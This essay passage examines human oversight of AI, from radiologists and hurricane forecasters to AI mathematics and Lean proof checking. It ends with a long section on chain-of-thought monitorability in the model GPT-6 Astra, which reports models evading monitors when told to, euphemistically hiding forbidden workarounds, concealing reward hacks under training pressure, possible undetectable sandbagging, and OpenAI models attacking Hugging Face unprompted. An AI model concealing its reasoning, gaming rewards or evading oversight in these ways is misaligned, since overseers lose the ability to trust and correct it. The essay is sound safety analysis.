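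In a vote, however, the others can outvote a doctor who is wrong, which they can't do when that doctor has the final say. The study supports asking doctors for independent opinions, but it doesn't show that letting them replace an AI's diagnosis improves it. The fake-review experiment did give people the final say, and they made the results worse.

The Swedish mammography trial found benefits from using AI, but it leaves open whether radiologists improve results when they overrule it. About 106,000 women had their scans read either by two radiologists or by radiologists using AI (Gommers et al., *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 2026). Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not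 statistically significant.

In the trial, radiologists with AI found 805 of every 1,000 cancers, a clear benefit over ordinary screening, in which pairs of radiologists found 738. But no group in the trial had AI read the scans alone. If AI alone would have found 780 of those cancers, the radiologists added 25, but if it would have found 830, they dismissed 25 real ones. The results are equally consistent with both possibilities, and a full answer would also require the AI's own false alarm rate. The trial can therefore help a hospital choose between current practice and AI support, but not decide whether the radiologist should have the final say.

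### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

The US National Hurricane Center publishes one official forecast for each storm. Its specialists look at many computer models and then decide where they think the storm will go and how strong it will become. Since June 2025 those models have included AI systems, including one from Google DeepMind. The specialists can therefore see the AI forecasts before making their own, and anyone can later compare both with the storm's actual track and strength.

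DeepMind's model has predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecast. Miami hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that it was up to 30% better at five days. The figures covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6, 2026. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that AI models also beat the official forecast at nearly every range in the 2025 Atlantic season. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast on storm strength.

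Synergy, as defined earlier, was negative for storm paths, because the specialists would have had smaller average errors if they had copied the model. Part of the loss was deliberate. Models can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours as new runs arrive, so forecasters change their prediction gradually until they are sure a shift is real. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. A county that orders an evacuation on Monday can't easily cancel it on Tuesday and order it again on Wednesday.

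For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest average error, but its predictions jumped around before settling on an eastward shift. The forecasters' official forecast moved steadily east, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought it homed in on the right track faster. This is one storm, judged by one of the center's own former officials, but it shows that the forecast with the lowest average error isn't always the most useful.

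People have also added value by choosing the right model to rely on. When Hurricane Melissa threatened Jamaica in 2025, DeepMind's model consistently predicted a westward track, a turn north and an extremely intense storm, while other models' predictions kept changing. A meteorologist quoted by ArcaMax credits the center's accurate forecast to its use of DeepMind's model. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes a similar case from October 2026, when conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start.

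Choosing between models takes judgement because each has its faults. In 2025, an AI model from the European weather centre predicted storms' paths well but underestimated their strength so badly that simple historical averages did better. A specialist who knew this could use its path forecasts and ignore its strength forecasts, but programs can learn to do that too. The US center's HCCA system blends the best models and corrects their biases automatically, and it had the best strength forecasts of the 2026 season up to early September. The European developers also introduced a correction in August 2026, which cut the error to a third when they tested it on the previous year's storms. In chess, too, programs took over choosing between engines.

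### Information that the machine lacks

Dan Brown, who runs operations at the hurricane center, thinks the specialist is now more important than ever. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), he says an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure. The best argument for letting people overrule a system that is usually better than they are is that they may have relevant information it lacks. When they do, the system's higher average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right in that case.

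An invented example shows how much depends on when people overrule a system. The system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. In 30 of the cases, a reviewer knows a relevant fact that the system lacks. The system is right in 10 of those 30, and the reviewer is right in 27. In the other 970 cases, the reviewer has no special knowledge and is right 70% of the time.

| When the reviewer overrules the system | Right answers out of 1,000 |
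|---|---|
| Never | 950 |
| Only in the 30 cases with private information | 967 |
| In those 30 cases and in 100 others chosen at random | 940 |

The private information adds 17 right answers, but 100 overrulings based on general judgement lose 27. So a reviewer with valuable information can still do net harm. The example also suggests asking for the specific fact behind an objection before accepting it.

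*Effective Generative AI* cites a 2022 study in which experts' intuition combined with an algorithm outperformed both the best algorithm and the best experts. The method was to start with the algorithm and adjust it using what people knew about specific cases, which is close to the second row of the table.

The hurricane results only partly support Brown's argument. The aircraft data he mentions should help most in judging a storm's present strength, and the official forecast matched DeepMind's model on strength, but HCCA did better than both. Forecasters also lose the advantage of having such data once somebody connects it to the system.

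Chess is the opposite extreme, because players and engines can both see the whole board. When the Gwern quotation circulated, one reader objected that nobody could generalise from games with complete information and limited options to all human work. Gwern replied that the people who had promoted centaurs as the future of work had been happy to generalise when chess supported their view. The reader's objection is still sound. A mathematics problem usually resembles chess, since the question contains everything needed to solve it, but someone who asks an AI to draft a letter to a difficult landlord knows many things that the AI doesn't.

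Average accuracy also ignores how much each error matters. The average track error of storm forecasts counts a 50-mile miss over open ocean the same as a 50-mile miss at the edge of a city. A reviewer who prevents one disaster in 10,000 cases might be worth having even if they make ordinary cases slightly worse. But when failures are that rare, nearly all of the reviewer's objections will be false alarms unless something distinguishes the dangerous cases.

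Accountability is a separate reason to keep people involved. Officials who order an evacuation have to justify it to the people who leave their homes. A forecaster can explain the decision and answer for it afterwards without changing the storm track the model predicted.

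## AI mathematics in 2026, with and without human direction

Research mathematics is now the hardest test of the ceiling argument, because in 2026 language models began to solve problems that people had tried and failed to solve. Most of the results in OpenAI's largest release came from a single prompt without further human guidance, while other results came from models that experts had guided for weeks. The unguided results show that a model can solve problems mathematicians had not solved, even when nobody corrects its steps. But hardly anyone has tried the same problem both with and without guidance, so we can't tell whether guidance would have made these results worse.

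### Results from a single prompt

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results were complete solutions and another 27% solved special cases. About 234 problems were therefore completely solved, or 6% of those attempted. Counterexamples accounted for 78 of the 372 results, so most of the work was proving general statements.

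One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge that narrows with height. The model's 199-page proof rules them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing than the others.

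Another result from that month involved even less direction. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is a puzzle in which n true-or-false choices must satisfy a set of rules. Each rule lists three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one of them must hold. There are 2^n combinations of choices, or about 10^30 when n is 100. Earlier algorithms avoided trying them all, but their exponent still grew in proportion to n. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this was true of every possible algorithm. In the new algorithm, the exponent grows more slowly than n. If it were √n, purely for illustration, going from 100 choices to 400 would double the exponent from 10 to 20, whereas the exponent of an earlier algorithm would quadruple.

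This case fits the ceiling argument well. Many researchers had built on the hypothesis, so a human grader might have marked down any step towards refuting it. Silver and Sutton warned about this kind of prejudgement. But nobody graded the steps here, so we can only guess whether a grader would have done harm.

In a third case, a person intervened without contributing any mathematics. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and made a second attempt only because Sumner told it to. This time it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound related to the zeta function, though not a proof of the hypothesis. Most of Sumner's messages were variants of "keep going". Anthropic thinks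 they helped, because the model had started out sceptical that it could make progress, but nobody repeated the session without them.

### Results with experts involved

*AdaBoost* is a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, giving more weight at each round to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Researchers had wondered whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) gives a counterexample, along with an unusually full account of what the people did:

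- They suggested directions. GPT-5.4 Pro often recognised the problem as open and refused to attempt it, so it needed a place to start.
- They decided which paths to abandon. The work took over 100 prompts in about two weeks, and a single reply could take two hours.
- They checked the solution. GPT and Claude reviewed it repeatedly, but human experts still found passages needing more explanation that both had missed.

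OpenAI gave its model lighter guidance in the First Proof challenge, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians had answered without publishing the answers. The rules bar people from helping the models. The Stack reports that OpenAI thought its model might have solved five. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising in earlier attempts. They also asked it for clearer proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI's experiment with step grades had shown that picking the best attempt can raise a score without improving any chain of thought.

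Google DeepMind's work on 1024-bit RSA, an older standard for encryption and digital signatures, also combined agents with human experts. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), the agents and experts found two weaknesses within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking many keys at once. "Guided by human experts" could mean that people picked the target, suggested the attack or rejected bad ideas, and each possibility would have very different implications for the ceiling argument.

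Sometimes people contributed mainly to the write-up. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that, for an earlier set of results, the model found the arguments and people then used it to help prepare the manuscripts. In a case discussed in vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, the model's disproof used a weaker version of one ingredient, and the human authors supplied a stronger version afterwards. vzocca adds that every technique in the disproof already existed and that the model's contribution was to combine them. A model can therefore go beyond what people had proved without the "non-human-like" reasoning that DeepSeek hoped for, and it may be enough to try combinations that nobody had tried.

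Confident claims about what models need from people have not held up well. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes a successful collaboration on homogenization theory, but concludes that false statements and misplaced confidence make fully autonomous proofs "impossible". OpenAI's release came a year later. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes agents that stop when they are stuck and write a report, because, according to the paper, an agent cannot get out of a deadlock by itself. A mathematician can then mark a correction or a new strategy on the report before the search resumes. The paper's claim may be true of those agents, but Claude got past 650 failed ideas with no mathematical help.

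### Why the two groups are hard to compare

The October release took three hours per result, while the human-guided AdaBoost project took two weeks. This difference doesn't show that guidance is a waste of time, because the AdaBoost team used an earlier model and worked on a different problem. The team also cautions in its paper that one project can't establish how models compare with people.

Failed attempts also mostly go unreported, since teams that guide a model for a month and get nowhere seldom publish. OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had tried, which gives a success rate of about 9%. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues, and the drop could reflect harder problems or less computing per problem. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much human direction the others involved.

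A success rate of 9% leaves plenty of room for guidance to help. If experts had rescued just 1% of the roughly 3,630 failures, they would have added 36 results, so they could have ruined nearly a tenth of the 372 successes without doing net harm. They need not have ruined any, because a team can run guided and unguided attempts side by side and keep whichever proof passes checking. But it is doubtful that experts could have rescued even 1%, because no expert knew how to solve these open problems, and in the guidability experiments, models often failed to use even correct help on problems far beyond their ability.

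A few studies do compare the same tasks with and without help:

- OpenAI later found a way to get similar First Proof results without human intervention, but The Stack reports that it had tested this on only one proof.
- *LeanCat* (2025) set models tasks in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to prove in a formal language. Some attempts started from a description in words, and others also included the exact formal statement. The statement raised success on medium tasks for nearly every model. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved none without it and 2.5% with it.
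- *HintMR* (2026) gave small models a series of hints. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model got stuck without them but found the answer with seven, although the first hint was a poor one.
- *Live Lean Triathlon* has 110 statements, from undergraduate to research level, which AI agents can attempt with three amounts of guidance. In one mode they get only the statement, and in another they also get a sketch of the proof.

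These comparisons support giving help when the helper already has something correct to offer. The formal statement in *LeanCat* is especially safe help because it makes the question precise without suggesting how to answer it. None of the four tested the harder case, in which an expert's hunch about an unsolved problem may be wrong.

Better evidence may come from First Proof. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* (aichats) describes a public track that accepts AI-assisted proofs from anyone who includes the full transcript of their exchanges with the model and a record of the cost. With enough transcripts, researchers could at least see which kinds of human message came before a breakthrough.

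### Checking a proof without steering it

People graded the steps of solutions to competition problems for OpenAI in 2023, but nobody could do that quickly for 722 research manuscripts. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can do part of the checking. An author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions and the steps before it.

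To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. If someone wrote 2(m − n) by mistake, Lean would reject the line even though the conclusion is true, whereas a person might miss the error.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that the kernel, the part of Lean that does the final check on a proof, is deliberately small, and that other programs can recheck the proof independently. These safeguards matter because a kernel bug could let a false proof through, and Lean has had one such bug.

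Lean can therefore provide much of what the audit argument asks for without the risk that the ceiling argument describes. Lean accepts even a strange-looking step if it is valid. It also doesn't need the model's chain of thought. The model can find a proof by any route, however unreadable, and the finished proof still has to pass. (It verifies only the theorem, so it can't detect, for example, a model that has been trying to cheat elsewhere.)

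Developers can also use Lean during the search, by giving the model Lean's verdicts or using them as rewards, as in AlphaProof's training. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not said whether its system worked this way. Even if it did, the feedback would concern only validity and would not favour human methods. The 2019 theorem-proving program also had such a checker and still stalled without human help, so the checker alone can't explain the later success.

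About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by a mathematician who works with Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for formal checking, because there was only one error and 55% of the manuscripts lacked code, so chance alone would put the error among them more than half the time. The better reason to trust Lean is that it would have rejected the faulty line. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

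### What the checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version carelessly stated for all natural numbers is false. The table adds an invented version with the opposite kind of mistake.

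| Formal version | Is it true? | Could it have a proof that Lean accepts? |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c are positive | Yes | Yes, but a very long one |
| a, b and c can be 0 | No, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ | No |
| a, b and c are positive, and c is smaller than a | Yes, because aⁿ alone is already larger than cⁿ | Yes, in a few lines |

The mistake in the second row becomes apparent because no proof will ever pass. The mistake in the third row is more dangerous because Lean would accept a proof that has almost nothing to do with Fermat. Rewarding a model for passing the checker creates an incentive to make mistakes of that kind, which would be a form of reward hacking.

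It is easy to check that a formal statement means what it should when the statement is short. The formal statement of the new zeta-function result takes nine lines and uses the standard library's own definition of the function. The AI company Axiom also announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because wrong ones would probably have made the theorem false.

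For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main result, so "checked in Lean" doesn't always mean that the main result is proved. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena's author has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

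Models can write formal statements too, with mixed reliability. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested three language models on translating mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean. On a single attempt, between 20% and 33% of the translations compiled and were judged to keep the original meaning. With tools and repeated feedback from Lean, this rose to between 58% and 65%. The models were told to check the meaning before finishing, but only a compiler error could stop them from declaring success. Models have improved since, though the remaining errors are the kind Lean can't catch.

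Even running the checker can be difficult. Anthropic used an internal model to formalise a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project that Xena's author had been pursuing himself. The formal proof was 13 million lines long, and his computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Formal proof can settle a claim very quickly where people have done these checks. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community soon announced it had "full confidence" in the proof.

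### More of the human work is checking

Some mathematicians have shifted most of their effort from finding proofs to working on proofs they did not find. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a recent case in which AI did much more of the discovery, and mathematicians then checked, digested and presented the result. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that the work of checking OpenAI's October release fell largely on people outside the company. Some of the manuscripts also depend on others in the release. The one on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release, so a reader has to check all three before trusting it.

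Formal checking reduces this work, but it doesn't give anyone an understanding of the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, so he wants human understanding to stay central. He also mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding to AI as well.

A survey suggests that the same shift is happening across the sciences. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had affected their work. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. These are the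 scientists' own estimates, and backlogs could have grown partly because they now have more ideas worth testing. Most of them also have no equivalent of Lean to check their results, so a chemist, for example, still has to test hypotheses by running experiments.

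## GPT-6 Astra and the cost of keeping reasoning readable

Tools like Lean can't check most of the work people give to AI, so anyone who wants to check how a model reached its answer has to read its chain of thought. That became harder in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning revealed less to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Critics blamed Astra's reported use of recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes a word, but OpenAI is probably right that other causes mattered more. That is more worrying, because a company can abandon a design far more easily than it can stop improving its models.

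### Whether the text reflects the thinking

Auditing a chain of thought works only if the text is what researchers call faithful, meaning it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model solving the mask problem may write "six masks a day" because it needs the six for its next line. It may also have worked out 12 before writing anything, in which case it didn't need the six. A reader can't tell which happened. Training that rewards reasoning for pleasing readers will also tend to produce text that pleases them, whatever the network is computing.

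The reader is usually another AI. As AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes, developers typically have one model review another's actions and reasoning. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why the reasoning text has been informative so far. A network can do only a limited amount of computing per token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models have also been bad at leaving things out of their reasoning, even when told to. The first reason doesn't apply to easy problems, because a model that can answer without writing anything down doesn't need its written steps to be true.

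One test of faithfulness is to add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should show its influence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this test and two others. In one, a monitor has to work out which steps a model took on a problem with few possible routes, and in the other, whether the model cheated on a coding task. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

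OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The Astra tests support this, and they also show that monitors generally do better when the chain of thought is longer. But the chain of thought is an incomplete account of how the model reaches its answers. In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", information added to the questions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that information. Oddly, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

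### Reading the reasoning without grading it

In a 2025 position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and others, Korbak and colleagues argued that reading chains of thought is imperfect, like every other known way of overseeing AI, and will miss some misbehaviour. They still found it promising and recommended investing in it alongside other safety methods. Because it may be fragile, they also recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and the European Union's code of practice turns this into a filing to its AI Office.

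The practical advice is to read the reasoning but not to reward or penalise what it contains. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reported that penalising a model's bad thoughts can teach it to hide them.

Google has since reported a similar effect in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The card describes a small training run, not part of any product, that put pressure on the reasoning text. During the run, the share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If the hacks themselves rose by as much, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in a comparable run without this pressure, so the pressure is the likely cause.

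In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company tries not to supervise reasoning because training that scores only the outcome gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it. DeepSeek, by contrast, restyled R1's reasoning for users and rewarded the model for reasoning in one language. That reward lowered measured performance only slightly.

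The rule is hard to keep. Pachocki writes that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and that developers have to supervise many of these exchanges. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), also cites a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally put training pressure on its models' reasoning. He suggests that this may be why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did.

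Keeping reasoning readable also conflicts with process supervision, which OpenAI recommended in 2023 partly on safety grounds. OpenAI now avoids putting that kind of pressure on the reasoning, also on safety grounds. (Its experiment with step grades is consistent with this, since it didn't train the solver on the grades.) The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges the conflict in an issue brief and allows that future research may favour process supervision even if that makes reasoning harder to monitor.

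The better policy probably depends on the main risk. Grading the steps makes sense if that risk is an honest mistake, such as "2 days in a day". If the risk is that the model will deliberately do something its reader would object to, grading may just train it to leave out the lines that reveal it.

### How well models control their own reasoning

A model can disguise its reasoning only if it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of this ability, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The researchers tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks based on existing benchmarks. Each task included an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. Each model obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models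 often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and more training. In one small open model, reinforcement learning reduced control more than tenfold. Telling models that they were being monitored increased it slightly.

OpenAI found the low scores reassuring because a model that can't reason in lowercase when told to probably can't keep a plan out of its reasoning either. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. An ideal test would use a model with harmful goals of its own, but they tested only whether models could follow a user's instructions.

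Low control has a drawback for users as well. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, reviewers found errors best in plain step-by-step text, but a user who asks a model to reason in that format may not get it. A teacher who asks the model to use only methods the class has learned may not get that either. Users can still ask for a particular layout in the answer, or insert text into the reasoning if the software allows it. Giving users more control would be hard to do without also making concealment easier, because a model needs much the same skill to leave something out on request as to leave it out to avoid detection.

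The 15.4% maximum also did not account for at least one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cheng wrote in October that it had stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody had noticed because it came out before the test existed. By October, Astra had also exceeded the March scores.

### Recurrent depth, step by step

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that it used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. A language model consists of a stack of layers, each a set of calculations with its own learned settings. An ordinary model writes each token as follows:

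1. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers.
2. The numbers pass through every layer once, and each layer adjusts them.
3. The result gives every possible next token a probability. The model picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

Recurrent depth changes the second step. The numbers pass through some of the layers, then repeat those layers, perhaps several times, before the model picks a token. Sify reports the researcher Sebastian Raschka's explanation that the model reuses its layers instead of adding more.

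A hypothetical model with 60 layers that runs the middle 20 three times would put its input through 20 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 100 layers of calculation while storing only 60. In the mask problem, the six might appear after the first round and the twelve after the second. The model would then write only 12, and the six would exist only as numbers inside the network. Real networks are unlikely to divide the work so neatly.

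How much this hinders an auditor depends on how many times the model runs its middle layers. An ordinary 60-layer model can do up to 60,000 layers of calculation in sequence while writing 1,000 tokens, but it has to pass the result through a written token after at most 60 layers. The looped model has to do so after at most 100. If it ran its middle layers 3,000 times, it could do as much calculation between one token and the next as the ordinary model does over a whole chain of thought, and the text might contain almost none of the reasoning.

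The technique is attractive because it can lower costs. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that it can make models considerably more efficient. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that never becomes readable text.) Neither source gives a figure for these gains.

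OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scores 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for Sol. OpenAI reports these gains for the model as a whole and doesn't attribute them to recurrent depth, so they can't show how much performance it would have lost by leaving the technique out.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI and AISI both tested Astra before its release. The system card gives these results:

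| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an instruction about its reasoning, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed an instruction about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of mathematics problems it solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The minutes in the last row estimate how long a person would need to solve the problem. AISI warns that the figure for Astra may be too high because its training data could have included similar problems. AISI's December results show a similar jump. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes for a strong student, while earlier models solved problems rated at no more than about 6 minutes.

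In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and it still got the answer right. A trivia question can be answered without written reasoning, so it is easy to write something irrelevant. But Astra also alternated capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation that did require written reasoning.

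OpenAI also ran its standard monitoring tests, without asking Astra to hide anything. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning gave the monitor less information than Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Astra's wording was also more euphemistic. On some coding tasks, it described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint.

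Monitors given only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. One good reason was that Astra's final answers acknowledged a hint more often. But in one test, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding the violation. Monitors given both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse with Astra.

Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, especially if the monitor had access only to its reasoning. Monitors that also had access to its actions caught far more. OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming on a test, because a deliberate failure can look like a genuine one. But it found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

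Mowshowitz thinks this conclusion is too optimistic, because a model whose reasoning is monitored could still write down the harmless parts of a harmful plan. The objection is fair, though it doesn't show that Astra can do this successfully. OpenAI's test used mathematics problems as the secret task, and stray mathematics is easier for a monitor to detect than bad intentions behind harmless notes.

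OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests showed better behaviour overall. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Mowshowitz objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for better behaviour comes from reading Astra's reasoning, which has become less informative. The objection doesn't apply to tests of what Astra did, but those are less reliable if Astra could tell it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence either way.

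### The argument over the cause

After the first reports about Astra, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI had not yet published the system card, and he noted that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited. His main worry was that OpenAI would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely in numbers. He had recently seen why readable reasoning matters, when he and other outside investigators relied heavily on the chains of thought of several OpenAI models to work out how they had come to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to.

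Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, feared that competitors would go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to help set an industry standard.

Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here is how much sequential calculation a model can do before it has to write a token. GPT-4, released in 2023, couldn't do much in one step, so Hashim concludes that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. Thomas Larsen, who had called the news "very bad if true", wrote after the reply that the design was less bad than he had assumed.

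The reply mostly answers the fear that Astra reasons in secret for long stretches, but it leaves open why monitorability fell. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. It found that this control rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in earlier models. In the launch post, OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to Astra's greater control on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

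Mowshowitz doubts this is the whole explanation. Based on the earlier trend, he would have expected Astra to solve problems of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, but AISI measured about 30 minutes. He suspects a change in design or training, possibly one that OpenAI made without realising its effect. The gap is suspicious, but it depends on his own estimate of the trend and on AISI's result, which AISI warned may be too high.

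In November, OpenAI published a more detailed study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase control, which agrees with OpenAI's earlier claim that architecture did not cause the rise in control. It also found that some architectural changes help models reason without text, as do improvements in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This makes it harder to rule out architecture as a cause of the wider decline, because a model that reasons better without text gives a monitor less to read.

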